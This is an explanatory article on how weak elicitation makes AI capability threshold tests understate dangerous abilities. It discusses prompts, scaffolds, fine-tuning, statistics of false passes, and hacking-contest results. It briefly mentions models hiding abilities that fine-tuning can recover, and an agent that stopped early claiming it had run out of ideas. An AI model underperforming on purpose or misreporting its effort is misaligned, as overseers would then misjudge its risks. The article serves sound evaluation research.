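# Under-elicitation as a one-sided error in AI capability threshold decisions

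## What is a capability threshold test, and what does it mean to under-elicit a model?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards on a model. These dangerous abilities include helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks and automating AI research. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test whether a new model has reached one of these levels before they release it, and government institutes in several countries run their own tests.

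Test results depend on both the model and how the testers use it. The same model may fail a task when asked once in a plain sentence, but complete it when given detailed instructions, a programming environment and twenty attempts. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a trained model can do. Testers under-elicit a model when they do less of this work than the people who might later misuse the model would. The model then looks less capable than it is, and the developer may leave out safeguards it needs.

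### From a threat to a verdict

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts from the decision that a test is supposed to inform and works down to the test. In its example, an official has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it would enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official first narrows the threat to insiders, meaning developers who already work for the operator of the infrastructure. The official then identifies the skill these insiders lack, which is "lateral movement", or getting from one machine inside a network to other, more important ones. Ordinary programming and scouting the network from outside are no obstacle to them. Finally, the official sets the threshold, which the system reaches if, 10% of the time, it can write code that moves through the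 network and does damage, for example by wiping a server. Gekker and colleagues want all parties to agree on this definition beforehand, so that nobody disputes it once the results are in.

Testers cannot attack a real power company to see whether the model helps, so they use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that require the same skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind maps each threshold to a score on a set of such tasks and introduces safeguards against misuse only if the tests reveal the dangerous capability. The evaluation group METR (2024) published an example protocol with more practical detail. Testers improve the model's performance on a set of practice tasks, then run it several times on each of a separate set of test tasks, with a fixed allowance of tokens (pieces of text). The combined score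 determines which level of safeguards METR recommends.

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, Anthropic placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. Three weeks later, in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same verdict on that model, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Any error in the first verdict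 could therefore have carried over to the second.

OpenAI names its thresholds High and Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological evaluations for each. A verdict therefore concerns one threshold at a time. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the two models it released together in November 2026 both reach Critical for cybersecurity, but only Astra reaches High for AI self-improvement.

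In practice the cut-off is often vaguer than the 10% in the worked example. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 against CB-2, teams wrote reports with the model's help, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the below-threshold verdict but complained that it was unclear what higher number would have changed it. With a fixed cut-off, an outsider can at least ask how far off a score would have to be to change the verdict. When a developer instead weighs many results together, a score that is too low because of under-elicitation still influences the verdict, but it is much harder to say by how much.

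### Two ways to be wrong

Testing terms are confusing here because a high score on a threshold test is bad news. A model "passes" when testers judge it to be below the threshold. A false pass is a below-threshold verdict on a model that is at or above it. The opposite mistake, a false alarm, is a verdict that the model has reached the threshold when it has not.

Gekker and colleagues point out that a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to decisions with serious risks, while an overly strict one needlessly limits development and use, and may have lost its credibility by the time a real danger appears. A developer that suffers a false alarm has every reason to look for the fault in the test, but a false pass gives nobody at the company an immediate reason to look again, and the first evidence of it may come from someone who misuses the model.

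### What elicitation consists of

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes elicitation experiments as a way to unlock or enhance abilities that a model already has after training. The techniques in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include better prompts, access to tools and the software around the model, as well as picking the best of several answers and having copies of the model criticise one another. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) also counts fine-tuning and the use of more computation. Suppose that the task is to find a security flaw in a program and to prove it by making the program crash. The parts of elicitation would then look like this:

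- The prompt is the written instruction. "Go through every place where the program accepts outside input, and check each one" will probably get further than "find the flaw".
- Tools let the model act. With a command line it can run the program and see whether it crashes, where otherwise it would have to guess from the code.
- A scaffold is the software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. It passes the output of each command back to the model and asks what to do next.
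- Several attempts help when success is easy to recognise. The testers can let the model try twenty times and keep the one attempt that crashes the program.
- Fine-tuning is a small amount of further training, for instance on worked examples of similar flaws.
- The inference budget is the computation that the model may spend on one attempt, usually counted in tokens. If the budget runs out halfway through the code, the model will miss a flaw in the second half.

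Later sections cover how much difference each of these makes. As a rough indication, AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft". It found that methods were inconsistent and carried over poorly from one model or task to another, so it wrote a checklist for its own researchers. Much of the checklist is ordinary experimental practice: researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they are doing, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the data they tune on. They also report the techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't waste time on them. For the craft part, they find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help, such as asking the model to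 reason step by step.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, refers to AISI's protocol for one safeguard, which is to divide the test questions into separate sets. Testers should use a handful, perhaps two to five, to get a feel for the model's behaviour, 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final measurement. If they tune and measure on the same questions, the prompts will be fitted to those questions and the score will be too high. The network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Because it overstates the model's capability, it makes a false alarm more likely.

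Testers find it harder to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the test. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix and has little to do with the underlying capability. For example, the scaffold may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with plenty of its budget left. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR also recognises that a fix for one task can harm performance on another. A model that checks every step carefully makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. METR advises testers to correct spurious failures even during the final test, but to work on real failures beforehand, on the practice tasks, and leave any that remain.

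METR described these guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. METR's *autonomy evals guide* also acknowledges that the method can err in both directions. The score is too high if testers excuse a real failure as spurious, and too low if an easily fixed limitation goes uncorrected because it never shows up as a distinct failure.

Spurious failures occur even in serious testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 records of the institute's own test runs and found problems including refusals and faulty tool use. Refusals are especially misleading because someone who steals a model can train them away. One remedy is to test a version that does not refuse. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers tests of several variants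 of OpenAI's model, including one with no biological safeguards. But SecureBio had a short deadline, which people who want to misuse a model after its release do not face. SecureBio received access on October 26, gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13.

### Capability in whose hands?

What a model can do depends on who is using it. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, in the expertise needed to write good prompts and judge the answers, and in the computing power they can afford. They also differ in their access to the model. As METR points out, anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or downloads them because the developer has published them, can fine-tune it. Users of a widely available model usually cannot fine-tune it to the same extent, but there are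 a great many of them and they will try many different approaches.

The elicitation gap is therefore always a gap for somebody. If M is the score in the test, and C is the score that the model would reach in the hands of a stated kind of actor, the gap for that actor is C − M. Take an invented case in which the threshold is a score of 40% and the model scores 30% in the test:

| Actor | Score the model would reach with this actor | Elicitation gap | The below-threshold verdict is |
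|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | 25% | −5 points | correct |
| Skilled group | 45% | 15 points | a false pass |
| State | 65% | 35 points | a false pass |

One test has left three different gaps. The first gap is negative, since professional testers may well elicit more from a model than a novice would. Whether a test is well or badly elicited therefore depends on whom it is supposed to represent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accordingly defines elicitation as bringing a model's abilities to the level relevant to the test's purpose, which is not always the highest level anyone could reach.

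Some thresholds specify who is using the model. Anthropic's CB-1, for example, is about a person with a basic technical background. Modest elicitation still seems insufficient for testing such a threshold, because a novice can use a scaffold without having to build it. If someone more skilled publishes a good scaffold, the novice's score rises even though neither the model nor the novice has changed.

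More capable bad actors may put in much more effort than a developer's own testers. For this reason among others, Shah and colleagues call it naive to argue that outsiders will be unable to cause harm with a model because the testers could not. When Google DeepMind tests its safeguards, it compensates by giving the attacking team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

### An error that repetition does not remove

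Under-elicitation is a systematic error, or bias, so repeating the same test does not average it out as it would random noise. Suppose an airline accepts bags of up to 23 kg, but a worn spring makes the scale at the desk read 2 kg low. The clerk weighs a 24 kg bag four times and gets 21.9, 22.1, 22.0 and 21.8. These readings differ because of random error, which raises them as often as it lowers them. Averaging therefore reduces it, and taking four times as many weighings halves the typical error from this source. The 2 kg bias is in every reading, so averaging leaves it unchanged. After a hundred weighings, the clerk knows very precisely that the scale shows about 22 kg, and accepts a bag that is over the limit.

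Each measurement is the true value plus a bias plus a random error, and only the random error averages out over repeated measurements. In a capability test, the bias is M − C, the negative of the elicitation gap. Because a model's answers vary somewhat, testers run each task repeatedly and report an average. But if every run uses the same weak prompt, poor tools and small budget, every run falls short for the same reasons. A confidence interval calculated from those runs reflects the scatter between them but not the shortfall.

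With the scale reading 2 kg low, the clerk still turns away a 30 kg bag and rightly accepts a 15 kg one. The faulty spring changes the outcome only for bags that are over the limit by no more than 2 kg, which the clerk wrongly accepts. In the same way, an elicitation gap causes false passes among models that are above the threshold by less than the gap, and it does not cause false alarms.

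## Why does a confidence interval not cover this error?

As an equation, a test score is:

M = C − g + ε

As before, M is the measured score and C is the score the model would get when used by the relevant actor. The elicitation gap is g, and ε (epsilon) is random error, which averages zero. Only ε contributes to the width of a confidence interval.

In a hypothetical test, a model attempts 200 tasks once each and succeeds at 80, or 40%. The developer has set the capability threshold at 50%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of a pass-or-fail score, which here is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. The developer is concerned only that the true rate is higher than the measured one, so it calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is 1.645 standard errors above the score, at 45.7%. If random error were the only error,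 a limit calculated this way would fall below the true rate in only about 5% of tests. The limit is below 50%, so the developer judges the model to be below the threshold.

A commenter in the online discussion *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* suggested a similar rule, under which developers treat a model differently if the 95% upper bound crosses a specified level. But the commenter meant a bound on a forecast of the model's capabilities, which is broader than what the 45.7% bounds.

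### What the interval describes

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. The confidence interval is for the average score over that whole supply, with the same prompt, tools and budget. This average is C − g in the equation above, so an interval can be valid for it and still be far from C.

The random error comes from which questions were sampled and from chance variation in the model's answers. Asking more questions reduces both, while repeating the same questions reduces only the chance variation, with quickly diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Neither method changes the gap caused by under-elicitation.

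Another of Miller's examples shows how a single setting can change the average score. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from one third to 100% across the questions. At the normal temperature it scores 67% on average. At temperature zero it always gives the answer it finds more likely, so it is right on every question where its chance was above one half, and it scores 75%. Miller uses this example to argue that testers should not lower the temperature just to reduce noise. But it also means that a tester who uses the normal setting will get an interval around 67%, and adding questions will only narrow that interval, although anyone who changes the setting can get 75%.

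In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. In their audit of academic papers evaluating language models, only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether reasoning was on. In the rest, a reader can't tell which configuration produced the score, even if the score has a carefully calculated margin of error.

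Better statistics correct some false confidence. Questions that come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, carry less information than the same number of separate questions. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the 200 tasks in the example were as closely related, the upper limit would be about 57% and the model would not pass. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, includes a re-analysis of a public model comparison in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. A careful tester should make these corrections, which give a more accurate interval for C − g but don't bring it any closer to C.

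### Why the gap has a direction

An actor trying to get the most out of a model will use the best method available. Suppose a model succeeds at 31% of tasks with a plain request, 43% with detailed instructions, and 55% with detailed instructions and a debugging tool. If the actor can use all three methods, C is 55%. Testers who tried only the first two and chose the better one would expect to measure 43%, leaving a gap of 12 points. Testers who also tried the debugging tool would have no gap. No selection from the actor's methods could make the gap negative, because none of them has a higher success rate than the best one.

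Let p(m) be the model's average score with method m. C is the largest p(m) among the methods available to the actor. The test uses one of these methods, so its expected score is at most C. Trying more methods can close any gap between the two, but making more attempts with the same method cannot.

The argument holds only under four conditions. Testers must use only methods that the actor could also use, because professional testing can overstate what a lone novice would achieve. A success must count only if the model really did the task. The tasks must be no easier than those the threshold is about. The final score must come from fresh attempts, not the ones used to choose the method. If a test breaks any of these conditions, its score may be too high, which may offset some of the gap. Even if it meets them all, the argument is about the average, so a single test can still score above C by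 chance.

One objection is that real actors do not search perfectly either. C is what an actor could achieve, and one person with only a weekend may never find the debugging tool. The objection matters for a threshold about a single user with little time, but less for a widely available model, whose many users can copy one another's methods.

Each part of elicitation can only fall short of the best, so the shortfalls don't cancel out as random errors do. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of a test, including the tools, the scaffold and the use of reasoning. If each aspect retains 95% of the model's ability, and the losses multiply, 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. They acknowledge that treating the losses as independent is a simplification, since strength in one aspect can make up for weakness in another.

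New elicitation methods also appear after the test is over. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong elicitation, with the highest system settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because these techniques keep improving. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is uncertain how far the truth lies above such a bound. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

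A lower bound on a model's capability can show that the model has crossed a threshold, but not that it remains below one. OpenAI's framework still allows internal reviewers to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability if its scores on automated tests stay below preset levels. The company was more cautious when scores were high. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra, and it tightened security for that reason.

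### How often a dangerous model passes

Now suppose the model in the running example has a true success rate of 55%, which is above the 50% threshold, so it ought to be stopped. A model still passes if its upper limit is below 50%. With 88 successes in 200 attempts, the upper limit is 49.8%, and with 89 it is 50.3%, so the model passes if it succeeds 88 times or fewer.

If there is no elicitation gap, the model will succeed 110 times on average, with a standard deviation of 7. It would have to score about three standard deviations below that average to pass, which happens about 0.1% of the time, so the rule works very well in this case.

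With a gap of 12 points, the model succeeds at only 43% of tasks in the test, or 86 out of 200 on average. That average score is low enough to pass, and the model passes about 64% of the time. The supposed 95% upper limit is above the model's true rate of 55% in only about 4% of these tests.

Collecting more data does not correct this error. With 2,000 attempts, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the upper limit moves closer to the score, so a model can pass with as many as 963 successes, or 48%. This model will have about 860, so its chance of being stopped is less than one in 100,000.

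| Attempts | Most successes that still pass | False passes with no gap | False passes with a 12-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 1% | 29% |
| 200 | 88 | 0.1% | 64% |
| 500 | 231 | under 0.01% | 93% |
| 2,000 | 963 | practically none | over 99.99% |

The small test catches this model more often only because its interval is so wide that few models pass. The width is meant to allow for random error, but it also happens to cover part of the gap. Extra attempts narrow the interval and remove that accidental protection.

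More attempts increase false passes when the gap is large enough to pull the expected score below the threshold, which for this model means a gap of more than 5 points. With a gap of only 3 points, the model would succeed at 52% of tasks in the test, which is still above the threshold, and the rate of false passes would fall from 1.4% at 200 attempts to 0.03% at 2,000. In both cases, extra attempts make the verdict more likely to match the side of the threshold that the expected score is on.

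This problem is well known in other fields. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey that asked about 250,000 Facebook users a week whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points above the official figure, although a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people had much wider confidence intervals, which contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. The Facebook survey underrepresented people without college degrees, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and a larger sample drawn in the same way would have underrepresented them too.

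Bradley and colleagues express the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would be equally inaccurate. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, it was below 10. By the same calculation, 200 attempts with a 12-point gap in the running example are about as inaccurate as 16 attempts with no gap. Increasing the number of attempts to 2,000 raises the effective sample size only to 17, and no number of attempts would raise it to 18.

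In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend the survey, arguing that it performed well for its intended goals and that the method of Bradley and colleagues applies only to estimating one figure for a whole population and ignores measurement error. The survey's team had intended it mainly for comparing places, groups and dates, and a constant bias cancels out in a comparison. Similarly, a weakly elicited test could still rank two models correctly if it understated both models' capabilities by the same amount. This defence applies less to a threshold decision, because that compares a single figure with a fixed line.

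*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, derives a general rule that if the bias and the sampled share of the population stay the same, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. In the running example, the 12-point gap is 3.4 standard errors at 200 attempts and 10.8 at 2,000.

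A confidence interval can contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level because the estimate is biased or because its standard error is poorly estimated. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) examines evaluations that combine human ratings with automatic scores. The ordinary intervals from one potentially biased method contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time. Even an unbiased method could have unreliable intervals when there were few ratings, because the estimate of the standard error was unstable. More data would make that estimate more stable but would not remove a fixed bias.

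### A model of tests that give only a lower bound

The running example takes the size of the gap as given. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what determines that size when tests can only give a lower bound. The model places all dangers on a single scale of severity and assumes that each level has its own tests. The sensitivity of those tests is the rate at which they detect that an AI system has reached that level. Testers report the highest level they detect. The model rules out false alarms by assuming that tests never detect a level that the system has not reached, so it assumes that the error is one-sided rather than proving it.

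The testers' estimate is too low by more than some distance d if every test within that distance of the true level misses. If sensitivity is a constant k per level, the probability of this is e^(−kd), and the average shortfall settles at 1/k. With k = 0.5, the estimate is two levels too low on average. A system one level above the threshold goes undetected 61% of the time, and a system five levels above it 8% of the time. Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula, estimate minus truth, makes it negative.

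The paper's illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and compare a weak set of tests with one that is four times as sensitive. As systems progress to the top of the scale, the weak set never detects that the threshold has been crossed just under 10% of the time. If the sensitivity of both sets collapses above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had the resources to write harder tests, the weak set misses the crossing 40% of the time and the strong set still only about 10%. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity collapses, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, so even excellent tests for lesser dangers are of almost no use.

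Repeating a test does not help in this model either, because Bova and colleagues assume that an unchanged test gives the same result each time. Only new tests or a more capable system bring new information. They expect commercial competition to leave less time and money for writing tests of the most severe dangers. The estimate could then be accurate for a while and become badly wrong just past the threshold, after people had come to trust it because of its good record. They recommend dividing a testing budget between dangers close to the current estimate and more severe ones.

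The percentages are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues consider their assumptions unlikely to hold in practice. Real evaluations combine several sets of tests and can produce false alarms. They found it too difficult to work out a sensitivity rate from published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation. They note that METR expected its results for OpenAI's model o1 to be underestimates, because the agents had limited computing time and the testers had little time to improve the scaffolds. This gives the expected direction of the error, but not a value for k.

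## How much do better prompts, tools and fine-tuning raise a model's measured capability?

In experiments that change only the elicitation, the gains range from nothing to a doubling of the score or more, and they depend heavily on how good the elicitation was to begin with. Most of these experiments use programming or hacking exercises, because a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

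### How each method raises a score

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. If a model has to answer 23 × 47 − 19 immediately, it must get the whole calculation right before it writes the first digit. If the prompt tells it to work step by step, it first writes 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161. Having these results in the text makes it much easier to add them (1,081) and subtract 19 (1,062). Prompts can also include a few solved examples, which show the model what kind of answer the tester wants.

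Tools take over steps that a model performs unreliably. A calculator does arithmetic correctly, and a search engine can supply a fact that the model never learned. But more tools are not always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which the software company Vercel cut a model's tools from 15 to 2, and the model's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

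"Harness" is another word for scaffold. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a model retains nothing between steps except what the scaffold puts into its next input. The scaffold also controls what happens after an error and when the work stops. If a model mistypes a command, a poor scaffold returns no reply, and the model may resend the same command until its budget runs out. A better scaffold returns the error message, detects any repetition and prompts the model for a new plan.

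Choosing among several answers works because attempts vary. If each independent attempt succeeds 30% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one success 97% of the time. When success is less obvious than a program crashing, as with a mathematics problem, the tester can take the most common answer or train a second model to rate the answers.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use a new tool, or to follow a good working method without being prompted. It can also recover abilities that a model is hiding, which a later section covers.

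### Re-testing the same model

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these methods on one openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. With a single attempt at each exercise, the model solved 58% of 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high school students. Each method was then given eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost less than $36. The best method raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, which puts it above 81%.

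In that method, the model rewrote its own instructions after each failure and tried again, so part of the gain came from the extra attempts. But the method also did better than repeating the task with the same instructions. It suits an attacker who can start over, for example with a copy of a program on their own computer, but not one facing a login page that locks after a few failures, who has to improve the model in advance. For such cases, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 33 records of its own successes on practice exercises, and it improved on the test exercises too. Longer fine-tuning on the same records made the model's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

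None of this needed a stronger model or an outside expert. Wei and colleagues also looked at seven earlier evaluations, including ones by OpenAI and Anthropic. Some allowed repeated attempts, but none let the model refine its prompts or scaffold, and none fine-tuned it on its own successes.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, has a public leaderboard where many teams have entered the same models with different scaffolds. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the best and worst scores for the same model are typically 15.6 percentage points apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. If the leaderboard were a threshold test with a cut-off at 50%, whether this model reached it would depend on the scaffold. Some of the spread has other causes, since repeat entries with the same scaffold and model also differed, typically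 by 5.4 points.

Changing the scaffold also raises the scores of newer models. In the cases that Zhang and colleagues collected, a different scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.9% to 55.4% on a harder version of SWE-bench, and GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on a test of command-line work. The largest gains in the collection came from replacing a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for programming, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 34% to 68% and GPT-5 from 12% to 46%. Most of these figures come from other organisations, and Zhang and colleagues chose them to support an argument, so they do not show how much a typical change of scaffold raises scores. Zhang and colleagues also argue that adding more benchmarks does not average out the effect of the scaffolds.

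Controlled comparisons better isolate the effect of the scaffold, but they are usually smaller. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models, each with the same four scaffolds, on 15 simulated customer service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 26.7 percentage points, but that is a difference of only four tasks, and a score on 15 tasks has a standard error of up to 13 points. One scaffold was the worst for all three models, but another was joint best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. A tester who reuses the scaffold that worked best on the last model may therefore under-elicit the next one.

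Changing the scaffold can also matter when the total score stays the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that scaffolds can change which tasks a model solves without making it better overall. Suppose a model solves 50 out of 100 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but only 30 with both. Someone who tries both scaffolds, and can tell when an attempt has worked, will solve 70 tasks, while a tester who reports the higher of the two scores will report 50.

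### Open contests in hacking

A developer's testers are one team with one set of ideas. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a competition that the authors' organisation, Palisade Research, opened to outsiders. Earlier results had given them reason to expect that different teams would get different scores. Meta had reported that models succeeded on 5% of one type of security task, and a Google team raised this to 100% with simple changes to the scaffold. On the exercises that Wei and colleagues later used, the best published score had been 40%, and Palisade reached 92% after five weeks of elicitation work.

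The first contest, in March 2025, had 20 challenges, 403 registered teams and $7,500 in prizes. In each challenge, participants had to find a secret string, the "flag", by breaking a code or taking a program apart. Palisade set the difficulty so that its own agent (a model that a scaffold lets act over many steps) would solve about half of the challenges. That agent solved 14, but four of the seven AI agents solved 19. A team that had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold built one of the four. Another participant spent 17 hours on the second, partly on telling the model not to guess the flag and to inspect each task before choosing a strategy. The third was an off-the-shelf programming agent to which Palisade had added instructions for this kind of contest.

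The teams built their own agents, so the contest did not test one fixed model, but it shows how far a competent team can misjudge what current AI can do. It may have understated the difference, since a score of 19 out of 20 leaves little room for a better agent to score higher. Some of the most relevant experts were also absent. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for hacking, and none accepted, although one that it had not invited asked to join.

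A second contest a week later had 62 challenges. The best AI agent, CAI, solved 20, or 32%. Palisade's version of the off-the-shelf agent, which had done so well the week before, solved 5, or 8%. Its scaffold could not interact with other machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. In METR's terms, this was a spurious failure. A tester who had run only this agent would have reported a quarter of CAI's score.

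CAI's developers have since entered it in more contests. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that it came first in several, and they consider this style of contest solved for well-engineered agents. If they are right, such contests can no longer reveal much of an elicitation gap, because good and mediocre agents will both score close to the maximum.

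### An experiment in which scores doubled

In June 2026, Fulcrum Research's *Agents are under-elicited* tested whether general advice and simple changes to the scaffold would help on a task that rewards persistence. In the task, described in the companion post *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, an agent writes instructions that a second model uses to write poems. A third model, the judge, scores the poems by criteria that the agent cannot see. The agent studies the scores, revises its instructions and tries again. Each scored poem uses one "label", and the agent has 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels. Its final instructions are tested on new topics. A score of 0 is what the poem-writing model achieves without guidance, and 1 is what it achieves when it can see the criteria.

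Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent in most of the experiments. The changes that worked best were:

- A prompt that told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible, and advised it to test very different ideas, run controlled comparisons and keep improving.
- A "handoff" scaffold. Whenever the agent submitted its work as finished, the scaffold replaced it with a fresh copy, which received the instructions so far, a summary and all the earlier results.

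Together, the changes roughly doubled the agent's score at every budget. With a budget of 10,000 labels, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. Fulcrum Research divides the improvement into propensity, how much of its budget an agent uses, and efficiency, how much it gains from each label. At the largest budget, both were low without the changes. The agent normally stopped after about 2,600 labels, but with the changes it used about 9,800.

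The prompt mainly helped the agent get more out of each label. The agent did not use more labels, but it wrote about 1.3 times as many tokens. The effect appeared in models from more than one developer. With 1,000 labels, simply telling GPT-5.5 that high scores were possible raised its score from 0.13 to 0.41.

Forcing an agent to use its budget was less effective. When the scaffold rejected any final answer until the agent had used 95% of its labels, the agent used them up by rescoring old instructions in large batches. When the scaffold kept prompting the agent to continue, in 13 of 15 runs the agent eventually claimed to have run out of useful ideas, with more than half the budget left on average. The handoff did better because each new copy started with a short context. A scaffold that regularly condensed the agent's notes also did better. Both methods helped at smaller budgets too, where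 the agent was already using nearly all its labels, so the gain there came from using each label better. Some other changes didn't help, including a long prompt that urged the agent to try hard.

Poetry is far from any dangerous capability, and Fulcrum Research regards the tasks as a simple testbed. The prompt also truthfully told the agent that a near-perfect solution existed, which an attacker may not know. But an attacker can tell a model this whether or not it is true. The experiment also shows that a generous budget is not enough, because an agent may stop with three quarters of it unused.

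### What "equivalent training compute" means

The estimate that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times as much training computation comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They wanted to compare methods that researchers had tested on different benchmarks, where a gain of 10 points can mean very different things. Their common unit is the compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate in four steps:

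1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation T, without the method.
2. Measure its score with the method.
3. Estimate the amount of training computation, T′, that a model would need to reach the second score without the method.
4. Divide T′ by T.

For example, the version of Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) did better on school mathematics problems with step-by-step prompting than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. The larger version took about nine times as much computation to train, so the gain from prompting was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training computation.

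When there was no such pair to compare, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that multiplying training computation by a given factor always adds the same number of points. One method raised a mathematics score by 8 points, and about 200 times more training computation raised it by 20. The method's gain was therefore equivalent to multiplying training computation by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
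|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | about 9 on some mathematics tests, less on others | up to 10 times more computation per answer |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on mathematics and factual questions, none on translation | fine-tuning at 0.1% of training cost |
| Scaffold that explores and revises several solutions | over 10 on a programming test | about 80 times more computation per answer |
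| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained rater | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 200 times more computation per answer |
| Fine-tuning on carefully prepared scientific texts | over 67 on hard mathematics, about 5 on easier tests | fine-tuning at 10% of training cost |

Most methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who introduce a method may choose benchmarks that favor it. A large gain can also simply mean that extra training does little to improve scores on a particular benchmark. The calculated gain for fine-tuning combined with a majority vote was 1.2 million on one mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues considered some of the survey's gains implausibly high.

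The estimates also rest on older models such as PaLM and GPT-3. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for step-by-step prompting with more recent models, they found smaller gains. Reasoning models now work step by step without being prompted to, so a tester cannot expect another ninefold gain from adding that prompt.

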